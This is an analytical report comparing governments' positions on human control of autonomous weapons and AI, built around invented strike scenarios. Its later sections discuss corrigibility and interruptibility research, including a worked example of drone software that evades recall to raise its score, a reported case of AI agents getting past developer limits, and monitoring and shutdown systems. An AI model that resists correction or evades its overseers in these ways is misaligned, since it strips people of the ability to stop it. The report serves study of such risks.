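The British government's demand is much more ambitious and covers AI systems in general. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on a core principle, "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

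Burnham's main fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better ones with little or no human involvement. The government's AI Security Institute had told him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it was not certain. The institute also believes that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

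This fear differs from the one behind the military texts. An officer whose drone hits a bus has lost control of one weapon, but she can ground the rest of the fleet, and her government can change the rules. If people can no longer understand or direct the AI systems that design later ones, they may also lose the means to correct the mistake.

Self-improvement also weakens control that relies on limits set in advance. Engineers might allow a system to spend one night improving its own code, with a fixed amount of computing power and no internet access. By morning they would have a different system, but they chose the limits for the old one. The Geneva drafts dealt with a milder version of this problem in their rules on changed missions and modified weapons. In an AI laboratory, the same idea would require a person to assess each new system before it builds another. Burnham's call for human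 control "at every level" of development may imply this, but his office did not propose such a rule.

It proposed four "guardrails" instead. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The public should be confident that AI is used for good purposes and kept from bad actors.

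The first guardrail, "AI does what we want", comes closest to a definition of control. In Geneva, the person whose wishes count is usually the commander. Here, "we" could be a company, its customers, a government or humanity. A system that does what its manufacturer wants would be under human control and could still harm everyone else. Burnham partly addressed this by saying that elected governments serving the public must shape the future of AI, but elected governments also want different things.

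The word "always" sets a stricter standard than the "context-appropriate human involvement" that British diplomats preferred in Geneva. The two positions need not conflict, because people can keep control through an automatic monitor that halts a training run if they chose its threshold and can change it. But the government has not explained how much of that control may be automatic. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

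The United States will be difficult to persuade. Its explanation of vote on military AI left open the possibility of talks outside the UN, which could include the G20. But President Donald Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC News. The G20 adopts its declarations by consensus, so Britain, like the Chair in Geneva, faces the temptation to choose wording that the United States can interpret in its own way.

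### Who has to answer

A text on human control is easier to apply if it specifies which function people control, when they act and who is accountable for the result. These texts differ widely on the first two, but none names an accountable person.

| Text | Function | Moment | Accountable person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Implied: when leaders decide | None |
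| French, British and American pledge | Informing and executing that decision | Implied: from warning to launch | None, though "sovereign" suggests a national leader |
| Assembly resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | Command, control and communications; initiating decisions on use | None; "maintained" suggests continuous control | None |
| Assembly resolution on military AI, 2025 | None in particular | None | None |
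| Assembly resolution on civilian AI, 2024 | Automated decisions that affect users | Often afterwards, through review or redress | None |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | None in particular | None | None |
| British call, 2026 | AI systems in general, especially those that build others | "Always" | None, though developers must report risks and incidents |

The failure to name who must exercise judgement or control matters least for nuclear weapons, because national law usually settles who may order their use. In the United States, only the president may. Targeting software is used within a chain of command, so investigators can at least find the officer who approved a strike. But the officer may say that she relied on the software, and its makers may say that she was free to reject its advice.

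Self-improving AI may have no equivalent of that officer. If a system designs its successor overnight and the successor causes harm a year later, the engineer who started the process may have known nothing about the design. The company's directors would be the obvious people to hold to account, since they decide whether to let such a process run. The British guardrails would require developers to disclose what they know and accept outside checks, but do not specify who is liable if the checks fail.

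## The positions applied to one attack

In an invented case, a commander launches 20 loitering munitions at six in the morning. These are small drones that circle until they find a target, then dive into it and explode. She sets them to destroy any air-defence radar in a square of 20 by 20 kilometres over the next eight hours. At eight o'clock the enemy jams the radio link and she loses contact with all of them. At half past ten, an enemy crew parks a mobile radar beside a school, and a scout reports this to her at once. Ten minutes later a munition finds and destroys the radar, and the explosion kills several pupils.

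Weapons of this kind exist. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, is a loitering munition that homes in on radar signals by itself.

The Geneva definition covers this attack because the commander named a class of targets and left the munitions to select targets within it. The Chair's understanding, recorded in the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, is that the definition includes such systems. If she had sent the munitions against the four radars of one battery that her staff had already identified, the exception for a "specific group of targets" would probably have applied. The extra measures on control would then not have applied, even if the jamming, the school and the deaths had been the same.

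At six o'clock she could have estimated the risk to schools. Suppose the square contains ten schools, and a strike within 200 metres of a school endangers its pupils. The danger zones cover about 1.3 square kilometres, or 0.3 percent of the square. If eight radars each move three times during the mission and park at random, the chance that at least one of the 24 new positions is in a danger zone is about 7 percent. For a two-hour mission with six moves in total, the chance is about 2 percent. Radar crews don't park at random, so her staff would have to adjust these figures, but she could weigh a risk of roughly this size against the military advantage before launching.

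At half past ten she knows that a radar is beside a school, so she no longer has to estimate. The governments disagree mainly about whether the judgement of risk she made at six is still enough.

### Four questions for each position

All the states in the table accept that accountability cannot pass to a machine and that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts. The last column shows what each position adds about accountability. "Stated" means that the government or organisation said it in the September 2026 talks, "inferred" means that it follows from what it said, and "silent" means that the September statements on control leave the point open.

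| Position | Which decision did a person have to make? | When? | What had to remain possible in the fifth hour? | Who answers for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | Stated: whether targets are lawful and the harm proportionate | Stated: under continuous oversight | Stated: real-time control and timely deactivation | Stated: the human decision maker |
| Ireland and Norway | Stated: whether the use and its effects comply with the law in the circumstances | Stated by Norway: before launch, and again if changing circumstances require it | Stated: giving effect to that judgement. Inferred: recall, or an automatic stop when contact fails | Stated by Norway: individuals, so that no gap opens |
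| ICRC | Stated: what effects to expect from this attack and how to limit them | Inferred: before launch, with action afterwards where needed | Stated: deactivation in time | Inferred: those who plan and launch the attack |
| United Kingdom | Stated: what harm and what military advantage to expect | Stated: control measures can apply across the life cycle | Silent on recall. Inferred: any measure that her judgement called for | Stated: humans. Silent on which ones |
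| United States | Stated: what effects to expect, including civilian deaths | Inferred: before launch. Stated: later intervention where the law requires it and it is feasible | Stated: redirecting, suspending or cancelling, if feasible | Inferred: members of the responsible chain of command |
| Israel | Inferred: whether to activate the system, and within what limits | Stated: possibly all before operation | Inferred: nothing, if the use complies with IHL | Silent |
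| China | Inferred: which types of target to attack | Inferred: before launch, since China rejects constant control | Stated: built-in deactivation or self-destruction "as needed" | Stated: human beings, with no uniform standard for states |
| Russia | Silent on the particular decision | Silent: each state chooses | Silent: each state chooses | Inferred: the state, through its own procedures |

The table is about control and does not establish whether the strike was lawful. Its lawfulness would also depend on the military advantage, which the case leaves out. Destroying a radar that guides missiles at rescue helicopters might justify more risk than destroying one the enemy is about to abandon.

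### Shared words and different results

Sri Lanka, China and Russia all call for human control, but they would treat this mission very differently. Sri Lanka's standard would have required it to end by eight o'clock, because nobody could supervise the munitions after that. Under the position Russia repeated at the United Nations preparatory meeting, a state could claim that it had kept control for all eight hours if it considered a map and a time limit sufficient.

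China proposed a mechanism for automatic shutdown, which Ireland's stricter text did not mention. If these munitions had shut themselves down when they lost contact, as China's delegate said some small systems do, the pupils would have survived, even if no scout had seen the radar move. But China asked for this mechanism only "as needed", and it also wanted to delete the limits on area and duration. A designer who thought an automatic shutdown would make the munitions too easy to defeat could leave it out, and the commander could still launch them for eight hours.

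The United States, Ireland and Norway agree that people must give effect to their judgements. Under Norway's text, the commander did not meet the standard. The law required a new judgement at half past ten, and she had no means of applying it. She made her mistake at six, when she launched an eight-hour mission without preparing for a lost link.

The American text would require her to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack only to the extent feasible, and jamming made that impossible. This does not necessarily excuse her, because the minimum the United States set out in the United Nations session of 1 September includes an assessment of effects. An army that attacks air defences should expect jamming, and nothing in this case suggests that she was short of time before the launch. If she never considered losing radio contact, her assessment was poor. If she did consider it, limited the risk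 where she could and reasonably accepted the remaining risk, she probably met the American standard. The two approaches would therefore lead to different results only if she had taken this care.

Norway wants to limit the number of engagements. A limit of one engagement per weapon would change nothing here, because a loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks. A limit on the whole group could reduce the number of strikes. If the munitions needed new authorisation after five strikes, the jamming would block it and the other 15 would have to stop. Even so, this might not have prevented the strike beside the school, which could have been among the first five.

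The ICRC's recommendations would have stopped this mission earliest, although they do not call for direct control of the weapon. Its test for targets allows radars because they are military by nature. But it also recommends limiting autonomous weapons to "only situations in which civilians and civilian objects are not present" (quoted in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026). The square contained ten schools, so the commander could not have launched the weapon under that limit.

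That is a proposal for new law. The less strict minimum that the ICRC defended in September would have allowed the launch. But it also requires timely deactivation, so the mission became unacceptable under it when contact failed.

Israel and the United Kingdom both supported the phrase "control and human judgement", and both count decisions made long before an attack as part of that control and judgement. If the design, the planning and the decision to launch were sound, Israel's approach probably requires nothing further in the fifth hour.

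The British answer depends on what the commander decided. If she concluded at six that no strike near a school would be acceptable, she could have enforced that decision without a radio by entering a no-strike zone around each school. If she reached that conclusion but did not enter the zones, she failed to meet the British standard. If she never thought about schools, her judgement of the expected harm was incomplete. The British statement does not settle whether she also had to be able to recall the munitions.

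An enemy that discovers the no-strike zones can exploit them by placing its radars beside schools. The law of armed conflict forbids using civilians as shields, but the attacker must still meet its own legal duties if the defender breaks this rule.

### Who answers for the deaths

Sri Lanka's position is the strictest on control, but it might not lead to a conviction, since war crimes require intent and knowledge. The commander's last act was the launch at six, and she did not learn about the radar beside the school until half past ten. At launch she knew at most that there was a risk of about 7 percent, which is far from knowing that pupils would die.

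A binding version of the Irish or Norwegian text would remove this difficulty from a claim against the state, but not from a prosecution. The pupils' families could argue that the launch itself broke the rule because it left nobody able to act on a new judgement. Under the American approach, they would have to show that she or her superiors had not taken the care or the feasible measures that the law requires. Under Russia's approach, they would depend mostly on the state's own investigation.

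The enemy crew may also be at fault. Defenders must keep military equipment away from civilians as far as feasible, and this crew parked beside a school. The defending state could therefore be responsible too, but that would not remove the attacker's responsibility.

### A missile defence that reacts in seconds

This case replaces the munitions with a ship's automatic gun. The crew switch it on for an hour, watch it from a console and can switch it off, but they have only seconds to respond to each incoming missile. All the entries in this table are inferences.

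| Position | Does the radar mission meet its standard? | Does the ship's gun meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | No | Probably, because the crew supervise it throughout |
| Ireland and Norway | No, unless the munitions stop when contact fails | Yes |
| ICRC | No | Yes, if the crew can keep civilian aircraft safe |
| United Kingdom | Depends on the measures set before launch | Probably |
| United States | Depends on the care taken and what was feasible | Yes, with the same care |
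| Israel | Yes, if the planning was sound | Yes, if the planning was sound |
| China | Depends on whether the munitions needed a built-in shutdown | Probably |
| Russia | Depends on the state's own rules | Depends on the state's own rules |

Only the answers for Sri Lanka, Ireland, Norway and the ICRC flip, all towards acceptance. Speed may not be the reason, because the change to the attack also put a crew beside the weapon, shortened the mission and restored contact.

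A hypothetical unmanned air-defence battery helps separate these factors. It reacts as fast as the ship's gun, but its operators leave it on for eight hours and lose contact after two. In the fifth hour an airliner makes an emergency turn towards it, and they cannot switch it off. Sri Lanka, Ireland, Norway and the ICRC would have the same objections to it as to the radar mission, because they care whether people can still intervene when the situation changes.

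Singapore's air-defence example is therefore of little use for judging a weapon that operates out of contact for six hours. It also does little to show how governments' positions differ, since almost all of them would accept the gun.

### A comparison with UNIDIR's scenarios

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has published scenarios for working through cases like this one. Persi Paoli and colleagues set them in two fictional wars, one between the states Alpha and Beta and the other between Alpha and an armed group. The scenarios cover land, sea and air. Each describes a military situation, a mission and its targets, then gives options for using autonomous weapons. It does not rank the options or assess their legality.

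Two of the facts that decide the invented case, the lost link and the school, correspond to variables that UNIDIR suggests changing: degraded communications and the presence of civilians. Each variable has a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. Applied to the radar mission, the three versions of the first give different results:

- If the link holds, the commander can call off the strike. Norway and the United States would then probably agree that she must do so if the expected harm has become excessive, because intervention is feasible.
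- If the link is dead, they disagree about a careful commander, as described above.
- If the link comes and goes, she can send a recall order but cannot tell whether the munitions have received it. The Irish text requires a capacity to act without specifying how reliable it must be, and the American text leaves room to argue about whether an unreliable link makes intervention feasible.

The uncertain version is probably the most realistic, and it is also the one for which the proposed texts give the least guidance.

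The invented case also has a weakness, because it starts with 20 munitions, whereas UNIDIR starts with the military situation and treats an autonomous weapon as only one possible means. One of its questions is whether such a weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same effect. A pilot might attack the radar with a missile that homes in on its signal. She would decide minutes rather than hours before the strike, but she might not see the school either. The pilot would be the better choice here if a scout could warn her about the school before she fired. If nobody could, the comparison might depend on which weapon had the smaller explosion.

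UNIDIR also suggests starting from a lawful use and working back to the equipment it needs, such as a human override, resilient communications or precise geographical limits. For the radar mission, Norway's position leads to a dependable link or an automatic stop, while the British position could lead to accurate no-strike zones. An engineer could build either, but only the link or automatic stop would have helped at a place nobody had marked on the map, such as a barn where children were having lessons because their school had been bombed.

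The scenarios cannot confirm the answers in the tables, because UNIDIR offers no legal conclusions and leaves out national doctrine and rules of engagement. Governments have to add these themselves. The omission of national rules matters most for Russia, whose answers depend almost entirely on them. UNODA lists four workshops on the scenarios for delegates, held on the mornings of 31 August to 3 September, while they were also negotiating the clauses on control.

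UNIDIR's earlier research found that many disagreements about how the law applies to autonomous weapons are older disagreements that the weapons amplify. What counts as one attack in the radar mission is probably one of these. The commander assessed the mission at six, when the danger to a school was one risk among many. That assessment covers the dive that killed the pupils if the whole mission is a single attack, but if each dive is a separate attack, nobody assessed that one. The ICRC's standard, control over effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", is much stricter if each dive counts separately.

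## Stopping and correcting AI systems: the technical counterparts

The commander in the radar mission could not call off the strike beside the school because the enemy had jammed her radio link. AI safety researchers also worry about a case in which the recall order arrives but the software carries on or obeys only in part. They describe two properties that would prevent this. A system is interruptible if people can step in at any time and the system cannot disable their means of doing so. It is corrigible if it also cooperates with correction, even when its goals give it a reason to resist.

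### Interruptibility and the rules on deactivation

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define interruptibility as the ability of operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an AI agent's actions at any point, by means the agent cannot tamper with. Agents here are systems that carry out tasks with many steps and act directly on the world. The definition appears in the companion volume on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities in AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The table shows this definition alongside the Chair's clause on deactivation and the American proposals of 1 September.

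| | Singapore Consensus | Chair's clause | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes | Yes, by deactivating or neutralising | Yes |
| Pause | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes ("suspend") |
| Redirect | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Reverse | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Protection against tampering by the system | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| When it must be possible | At any point | "In a timely manner" | To the extent feasible |
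| When people must use it | The organisation using the agent decides | Not mentioned | When the rules on attacks require it |

The American text includes a duty to intervene, but the scientists' definition does not. Under that definition, an agent is interruptible even if nobody ever interrupts it, and Bengio and colleagues let the organisation that uses the agent decide when to intervene.

The phrase "at any point" is stricter than anything Ireland or Norway proposed. Singapore convened the scientists who wrote it, but Singapore's delegate in Geneva thought that even the Irish text implied a degree of control that is impossible in air defence. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the scientists wrote mainly about software agents, such as a program that edits code, which an operator can freeze between two steps with little disruption. For weapons, the definition would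 need an exception after what Finland called the point of no return.

Reversal is also more limited for weapons. Bengio and colleagues describe "undo" mechanisms that bundle an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together, which is useful if an agent has deleted files or changed customers' records. For a weapon, these mechanisms can only reverse steps taken before a strike. Operators could recall a drone, cancel a target it has passed to other drones, or restore an earlier target list.

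The most important difference is protection against tampering. The Geneva drafts required that people be able to deactivate a system, and a drone meets that requirement if its stop command works in a test. But the command may go to the same software that plans the mission, and then the drone stops only if that software acts on it. Bengio and colleagues want developers to place shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning. On a drone, this could be a separate circuit that disarms the warhead when it receives a coded signal and that the planning software can neither read nor change. The Chair's word "neutralise" arguably also covers an army shooting down its own drone, which works regardless of the software if the army can find the drone.

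Some governments ask for stronger controls on AI at home than they did in Geneva. According to Bengio and colleagues, a Chinese standards committee calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous AI operations, whereas in Geneva China wanted developers to build deactivation into weapons only "as needed".

### Why a system might resist correction

The standard account of corrigibility is the 2015 paper "Corrigibility" by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have incentives by default to resist being shut down or having their goals changed. These incentives follow from ordinary planning and do not require malice or a survival instinct.

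Suppose a drone's software always chooses the course with the highest expected score, and its designers award one point for each radar destroyed. If nobody interferes, the drone would destroy ten radars on average. There is a 30 percent chance that the commander will recall it before it has destroyed any. It could also fly behind a ridge that blocks her signal, but the detour would mean destroying one fewer radar.

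| Course | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Stay in radio contact | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |
| Fly behind the ridge | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The software chooses the ridge, although nobody programmed it to disobey. The detour is worth taking whenever the chance of a recall is above 10 percent. For a better drone that could destroy 20 radars on average, the threshold falls to 5 percent, so the incentive to avoid correction grows with the weapon's ability.

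One remedy is to award points for being recalled, but the award has to be exactly right. If a recall earns ten points, staying in contact is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10, which is more than the ridge is worth. If a recall earned 15, the software would score higher by provoking one, for instance by heading towards a hospital. Even the correct award doesn't reward the software for keeping the recall system working. If the receiver fails and switching to a spare loses half a point, the drone's expected score is 9.5 with the spare and 10 without it, so it leaves the receiver broken.

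Soares and his co-authors analysed a more general version of this remedy and found the same kind of gap. They wanted a corrigible system to tolerate correction, not to deceive or manipulate its operators, to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and to pass all of this on to any new system it builds. No proposal they examined met all these conditions. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) still treats it as an open question whether a system capable of resisting correction can be made corrigible.

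*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a different approach, which makes the software uncertain about what its user wants. Suppose the drone's software scores a strike by its value to the commander, and estimates a 70 percent chance that the value is +10 and a 30 percent chance that it is −20, because civilians may be nearby. Striking without asking is worth 7 − 6 = 1. If the commander knows which case it is and can stop the strike, leaving the decision to her is worth 7, because she would stop a bad strike and its value would be 0. The software therefore has a reason to keep the link open. That reason weakens if she often makes mistakes, and disappears once the software is certain that the strike is good, which an enemy could bring about by feeding the drone convincing false data.

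A weapon like the Harpy does not compare a future in which someone recalls it with one in which nobody does, so none of this applies to it. For such weapons, a jammed link is a much more realistic worry than resistance. The concern does apply to software that plans ahead and takes its own recall into account. Training can also produce resistance without any explicit plan. If designers train drones in a simulator where a recalled drone scores badly, the training favours drones that happen to fly where reception is poor. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that some learning methods avoid this bias and that engineers can modify others to remove it.

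Behaviour that undermines control is no longer only a theoretical concern in advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues call it a major practical challenge for safety testing, though they do not report it in weapons.

### Tools that fail and agents that resist

In Geneva, delegates mostly discussed autonomous weapons as tools that may fail. The clause on mission parameters comes closer to treating the weapon as an agent, because it addresses changes that the system itself might make. Italy supported the clause because it addresses such changes.

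But the clause protects the mission, not people's ability to correct the system. Nobody can recall the drone behind the ridge any more, but its targets, area and deadline are the same as before, so it has arguably not changed its mission parameters. The clause also specifies who may authorise a change but does not require a mechanism that blocks unauthorised ones. Rost, writing about hypothetical superintelligent authorities rather than weapons, argues that the power to correct such a system must be technically guaranteed and not merely written into law, a distinction that also applies here.

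China came closer to the problem in April 2018. In a working paper, it listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

- a payload sufficient to kill;
- no human intervention or control during the whole task;
- no way to terminate the device once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, regardless of conditions and targets;
- "evolution", meaning that the device learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

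In 2022 China used essentially the same list to describe the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable. The fifth characteristic covers more than malfunction, since a device that learns new abilities is working, perhaps better than anyone intended. But China's concern there is that the device will surprise people, not that it will resist control. China also listed learning and the impossibility of termination as separate characteristics, whereas corrigibility research is largely about how learning might make a system impossible to terminate. For example, a drone could have a working off switch when lawyers review it and later learn to stay out of the signal's range.

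The list also excludes very few weapons. On its most natural reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics, so a drone that learns in unexpected ways would be acceptable as long as someone could still switch it off. Few armed forces would want a weapon that they cannot stop and that kills regardless of the target.

Diplomats therefore did largely overlook resistance, with China and Italy as exceptions. Engineers have not solved the problem either. Bengio and colleagues state that the controls in their companion volume address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that work exactly as designed and effectively pursue the wrong goals. The drone behind the ridge is an agent of this last kind. Bengio and colleagues also list self-improving agents as a gap, because any assessment of such an agent soon goes out of date.

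An agent that keeps information from one session to the next may stop behaving as it did when its developers approved it. Bengio and colleagues offer more on this problem than the Geneva texts do. They recommend saving checkpoints, so that people can restore an earlier version of the agent, and monitoring it without relying on its own reports. If this were applied to a weapon, a unit could go back to the version the lawyers reviewed after each mission ended. The Geneva drafts instead relied on a new legal review after a significant change, which helps only if someone notices the change.

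### Where a limit takes effect

Indirect control in the Geneva sense consists largely of limits on targets, area, duration and scale. AI developers also set limits in advance, but they pay more attention to which part of the system enforces them. An eight-hour limit, for example, could be enforced by a timer in the fuse that disables the explosive, or by a line in the mission file that the planning software reads. Either would count as a limit on duration in the Chair's text, but only the timer would still work if the software misread the file or gave the limit too little weight.

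OpenAI, for example, uses several layers of enforcement when training its most advanced models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes them, and a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises the details. A sandbox restricts what a model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models look for ways through these layers. It relies on isolation at this stage because it does not think that alignment, training a model to behave as its developers intend, can yet prevent harm by itself.

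An officer could layer limits in a similar way, with a mission file that specifies the square, a separate navigation unit that prevents flight beyond its edge, and too little fuel for a long flight. Each layer would catch some failures of the others. The Geneva drafts would have allowed this but did not require it, nor did they require anyone to test a limit by trying to break it.

The comparison is also limited because a weapon must affect its surroundings to be useful. OpenAI can cut a model off from nearly everything during training, since the model's work does not require access to the outside world. A boundary around the square would have contained all 20 munitions, but it would not have protected the school, which was also inside the square.

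*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that a commercial supplier can change what a military system will do by updating its model, restricting its use or withdrawing it. Wei and Shu propose that the state should own the software layer that sets limits and approves actions, so that the state can replace the supplier's model. Their argument is conceptual and promotes their own design, but it supports Belgium's objection that a manufacturer's employee could satisfy a rule requiring "a human" to authorise changes. A company that can switch off a weapon remotely has human control over it, but an army might object to the company having that power during a battle.

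### A halt within 35 seconds

Governments argued about whether people must be able to stop a weapon "in a timely manner" but did not set a time limit. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system of the same name stops a model's output on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to pause or end a job.

A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how Control Room works. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alarm or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it does not. There is a delay because that software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking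 them at every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

In air defence, 35 seconds would be far too long. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 10.5 kilometres in that time. A Phalanx gun firing continuously at 4,500 rounds a minute would use up its magazine of 1,550 rounds in about 21 seconds, before the halt took effect. But a gun crew does not need such a system, because they have a switch that works almost immediately. Their difficulty is noticing within a few seconds that the object on the screen is an airliner.

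Noticing and deciding took most of the time at OpenAI as well. AI agents sometimes get past the limits developers set for them, and 日本時事新聞 gives the company's timings for one such case in September 2026. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the job was stopped about two and a half hours after that. Thirty-five seconds is less than half a percent of that last interval. OpenAI announced Control Room in November, after this case, so the company might now stop a similar job sooner, but a faster switch does not by itself make people decide faster.

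In the radar mission, ten minutes passed between the scout's report and the strike. With a working link, a halt that takes 35 seconds would have left the commander more than nine minutes to decide. But a decision that took as long as OpenAI's in September would have come far too late. A rule on timely deactivation would therefore have to cover the whole period from the first warning to the halt, whereas a test of the stop command measures only the last part of it.

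How the system behaves when it fails is at least as relevant to weapons as its speed. 凤凰网 reports that if Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. Engineers call this failing closed. The automatic shutdown China's delegate described, which happens when contact is lost, follows the same principle.

A data centre that fails closed on a false alarm loses only some computing time. Whether a weapon should fail closed depends on what happens when it does nothing. A drone hunting radars can usually fly home or destroy itself over a field. A ship's gun that shut down whenever its console failed would leave the crew defenceless against the next missile. A single rule for all autonomous weapons could not require both the drone and the gun to fail closed, but it could require designers to choose the safer state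 for each weapon and commanders to know which state their weapon will enter.

### A score for human control

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to combine corrigibility and human control in a framework for military AI agents. It identifies six ways in which a commander can lose control of agents that interpret orders in ordinary language, make plans and work in groups. The framework measures each on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the lowest value as the overall Control Quality Score. In Sahoo's invented example, eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing. After 23 minutes, the enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and three accept it. Five minutes later, the commander orders them to disregard the target. Two obey, but the third shifts only 40 percent of its sensor time away from it.

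| How control is lost | Measure | Value after the order |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misinterprets an order | Match between intended and actual meaning | 0.91 |
| The agent accepts a correction but largely neutralises it | Actual change in behaviour, relative to a target | 0.67 |
| The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's | Gap between their levels of confidence | 0.58 |
| Small actions add up to something irreversible | Share of an "irreversibility budget" left | 0.71 |
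| The operator's picture of the agent becomes outdated | Time since the last confirmed update | 0.80 |
| One agent's failure spreads through the group | Share of agents that respond correctly | 1.0 |

The score is therefore 0.58. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.4, a mechanism outside their planning removes some of their tools. In the example, the commander resets the noncompliant drone's beliefs about the target, and the mission returns to normal.

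Measuring corrections is valuable because it tests whether a system carries out the corrections it receives, which the Geneva texts take for granted. Pakistan and Ireland asked for a capacity to give effect to human judgement. An operator has little of that capacity if a drone acknowledges every order but carries out only 40 percent of each. Sahoo also proposes sending small, harmless orders during a mission to check that agents still respond, which a navy or air force could try without a new treaty.

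The numbers are much less convincing. The drone that carried out 40 percent of its order scores 0.67 for obedience, because Sahoo divides 0.4 by a target of 0.6. The alarm for that measure sounds only below 0.6, so the disobedience would not have triggered it. The restrictions took effect because of the gap in beliefs instead. Elsewhere in the same example, Sahoo appears to use a target of 1, which would have given the drone a score of 0.4 and triggered the alarm.

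The irreversibility budget has a similar flaw. Each action uses between 0 and 1 point, depending on how hard it is to undo, and an agent that has spent its budget must ask a person for new authorisation. This resembles the limit on the number of engagements that Norway wanted, except that it also counts smaller steps. But the remaining budget is one of the six measures. If a commander allowed a munition five strikes at one point each, its score would fall to 0.4 after the third, and it could then take only reversible actions. The munition could not carry out the other two strikes, even though the commander had authorised them and her control over it had not decreased.

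Engineers could correct both flaws by choosing better thresholds, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration against real systems. More fundamentally, the score measures obedience to the commander, not whether her orders are lawful, so drones that promptly carried out an order to attack a school could score close to 1.

Sahoo's rule for lost contact limits agents that miss a scheduled update to reversible actions until contact returns, which is milder than a shutdown. Like any automatic stop, the rule gives the enemy a reason to jam the link, a tactic Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". The proposed defences include keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random. These might confuse an enemy who tries to lower the score with false data, but an enemy can block every update without knowing the thresholds.

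## Monitoring and judging AI systems: the technical counterparts

A reliable stop command is of little use if nobody notices that the weapon should stop. Researchers have therefore studied the people who supervise automated systems as well as the systems themselves. Their concepts can be used to test governments' demands in Geneva for judgement, knowledge and accountability.

### In the loop and on the loop

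Engineers often describe the human role by a person's place in the control loop, the cycle in which a system takes in data, chooses an action and carries it out. An operator is in the loop if the system needs the operator's approval to act, as when a drone finds a tank but cannot fire until the operator presses a button. An operator is on the loop if the system acts by itself while the operator watches and can step in, like the crew beside a ship's automatic gun. The commander of the radar mission was on the loop at best, and she was out of the loop after the enemy jammed her link at eight o'clock.

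These phrases describe a person's position relative to the system when it acts, while most UN terms describe the person's decision or power, so the two vocabularies only partly overlap. An operator who approves every strike without looking is in the loop but exercises neither appropriate human judgement nor meaningful human control. An officer who studies a valley, limits a drone to it for forty minutes and then loses contact is out of the loop. Yet she may satisfy the adopted phrase, "control and human judgement", because most governments accept indirect control. The British term, "human involvement", also covers testers and lawyers who take no part in operating the system.

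"On the loop" comes closest to the continuous oversight that Sri Lanka wanted. But watching a system does not guarantee influence over it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that a supervisor may be ineffective if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

A rule requiring a person to always be in the loop would go further than most governments want, because it would ban armed forces from using autonomous weapons in their autonomous mode.

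### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked when a supervisor makes a real difference. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that she can change what the system does or what follows from it;
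- knowledge (they call it "epistemic access") of the risk and of the action that would reduce it;
- self-control, meaning that she can choose an action and carry it through, which she cannot do if she is exhausted or her mind has wandered;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly.

On their account, someone with causal power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An effective overseer is therefore morally responsible and also has the right intentions.

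A stop button that does not work is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, and it does not count as causal power. The commander of the surveillance drone had something close to a pseudo-option, because the drone responded only partly to her commands.

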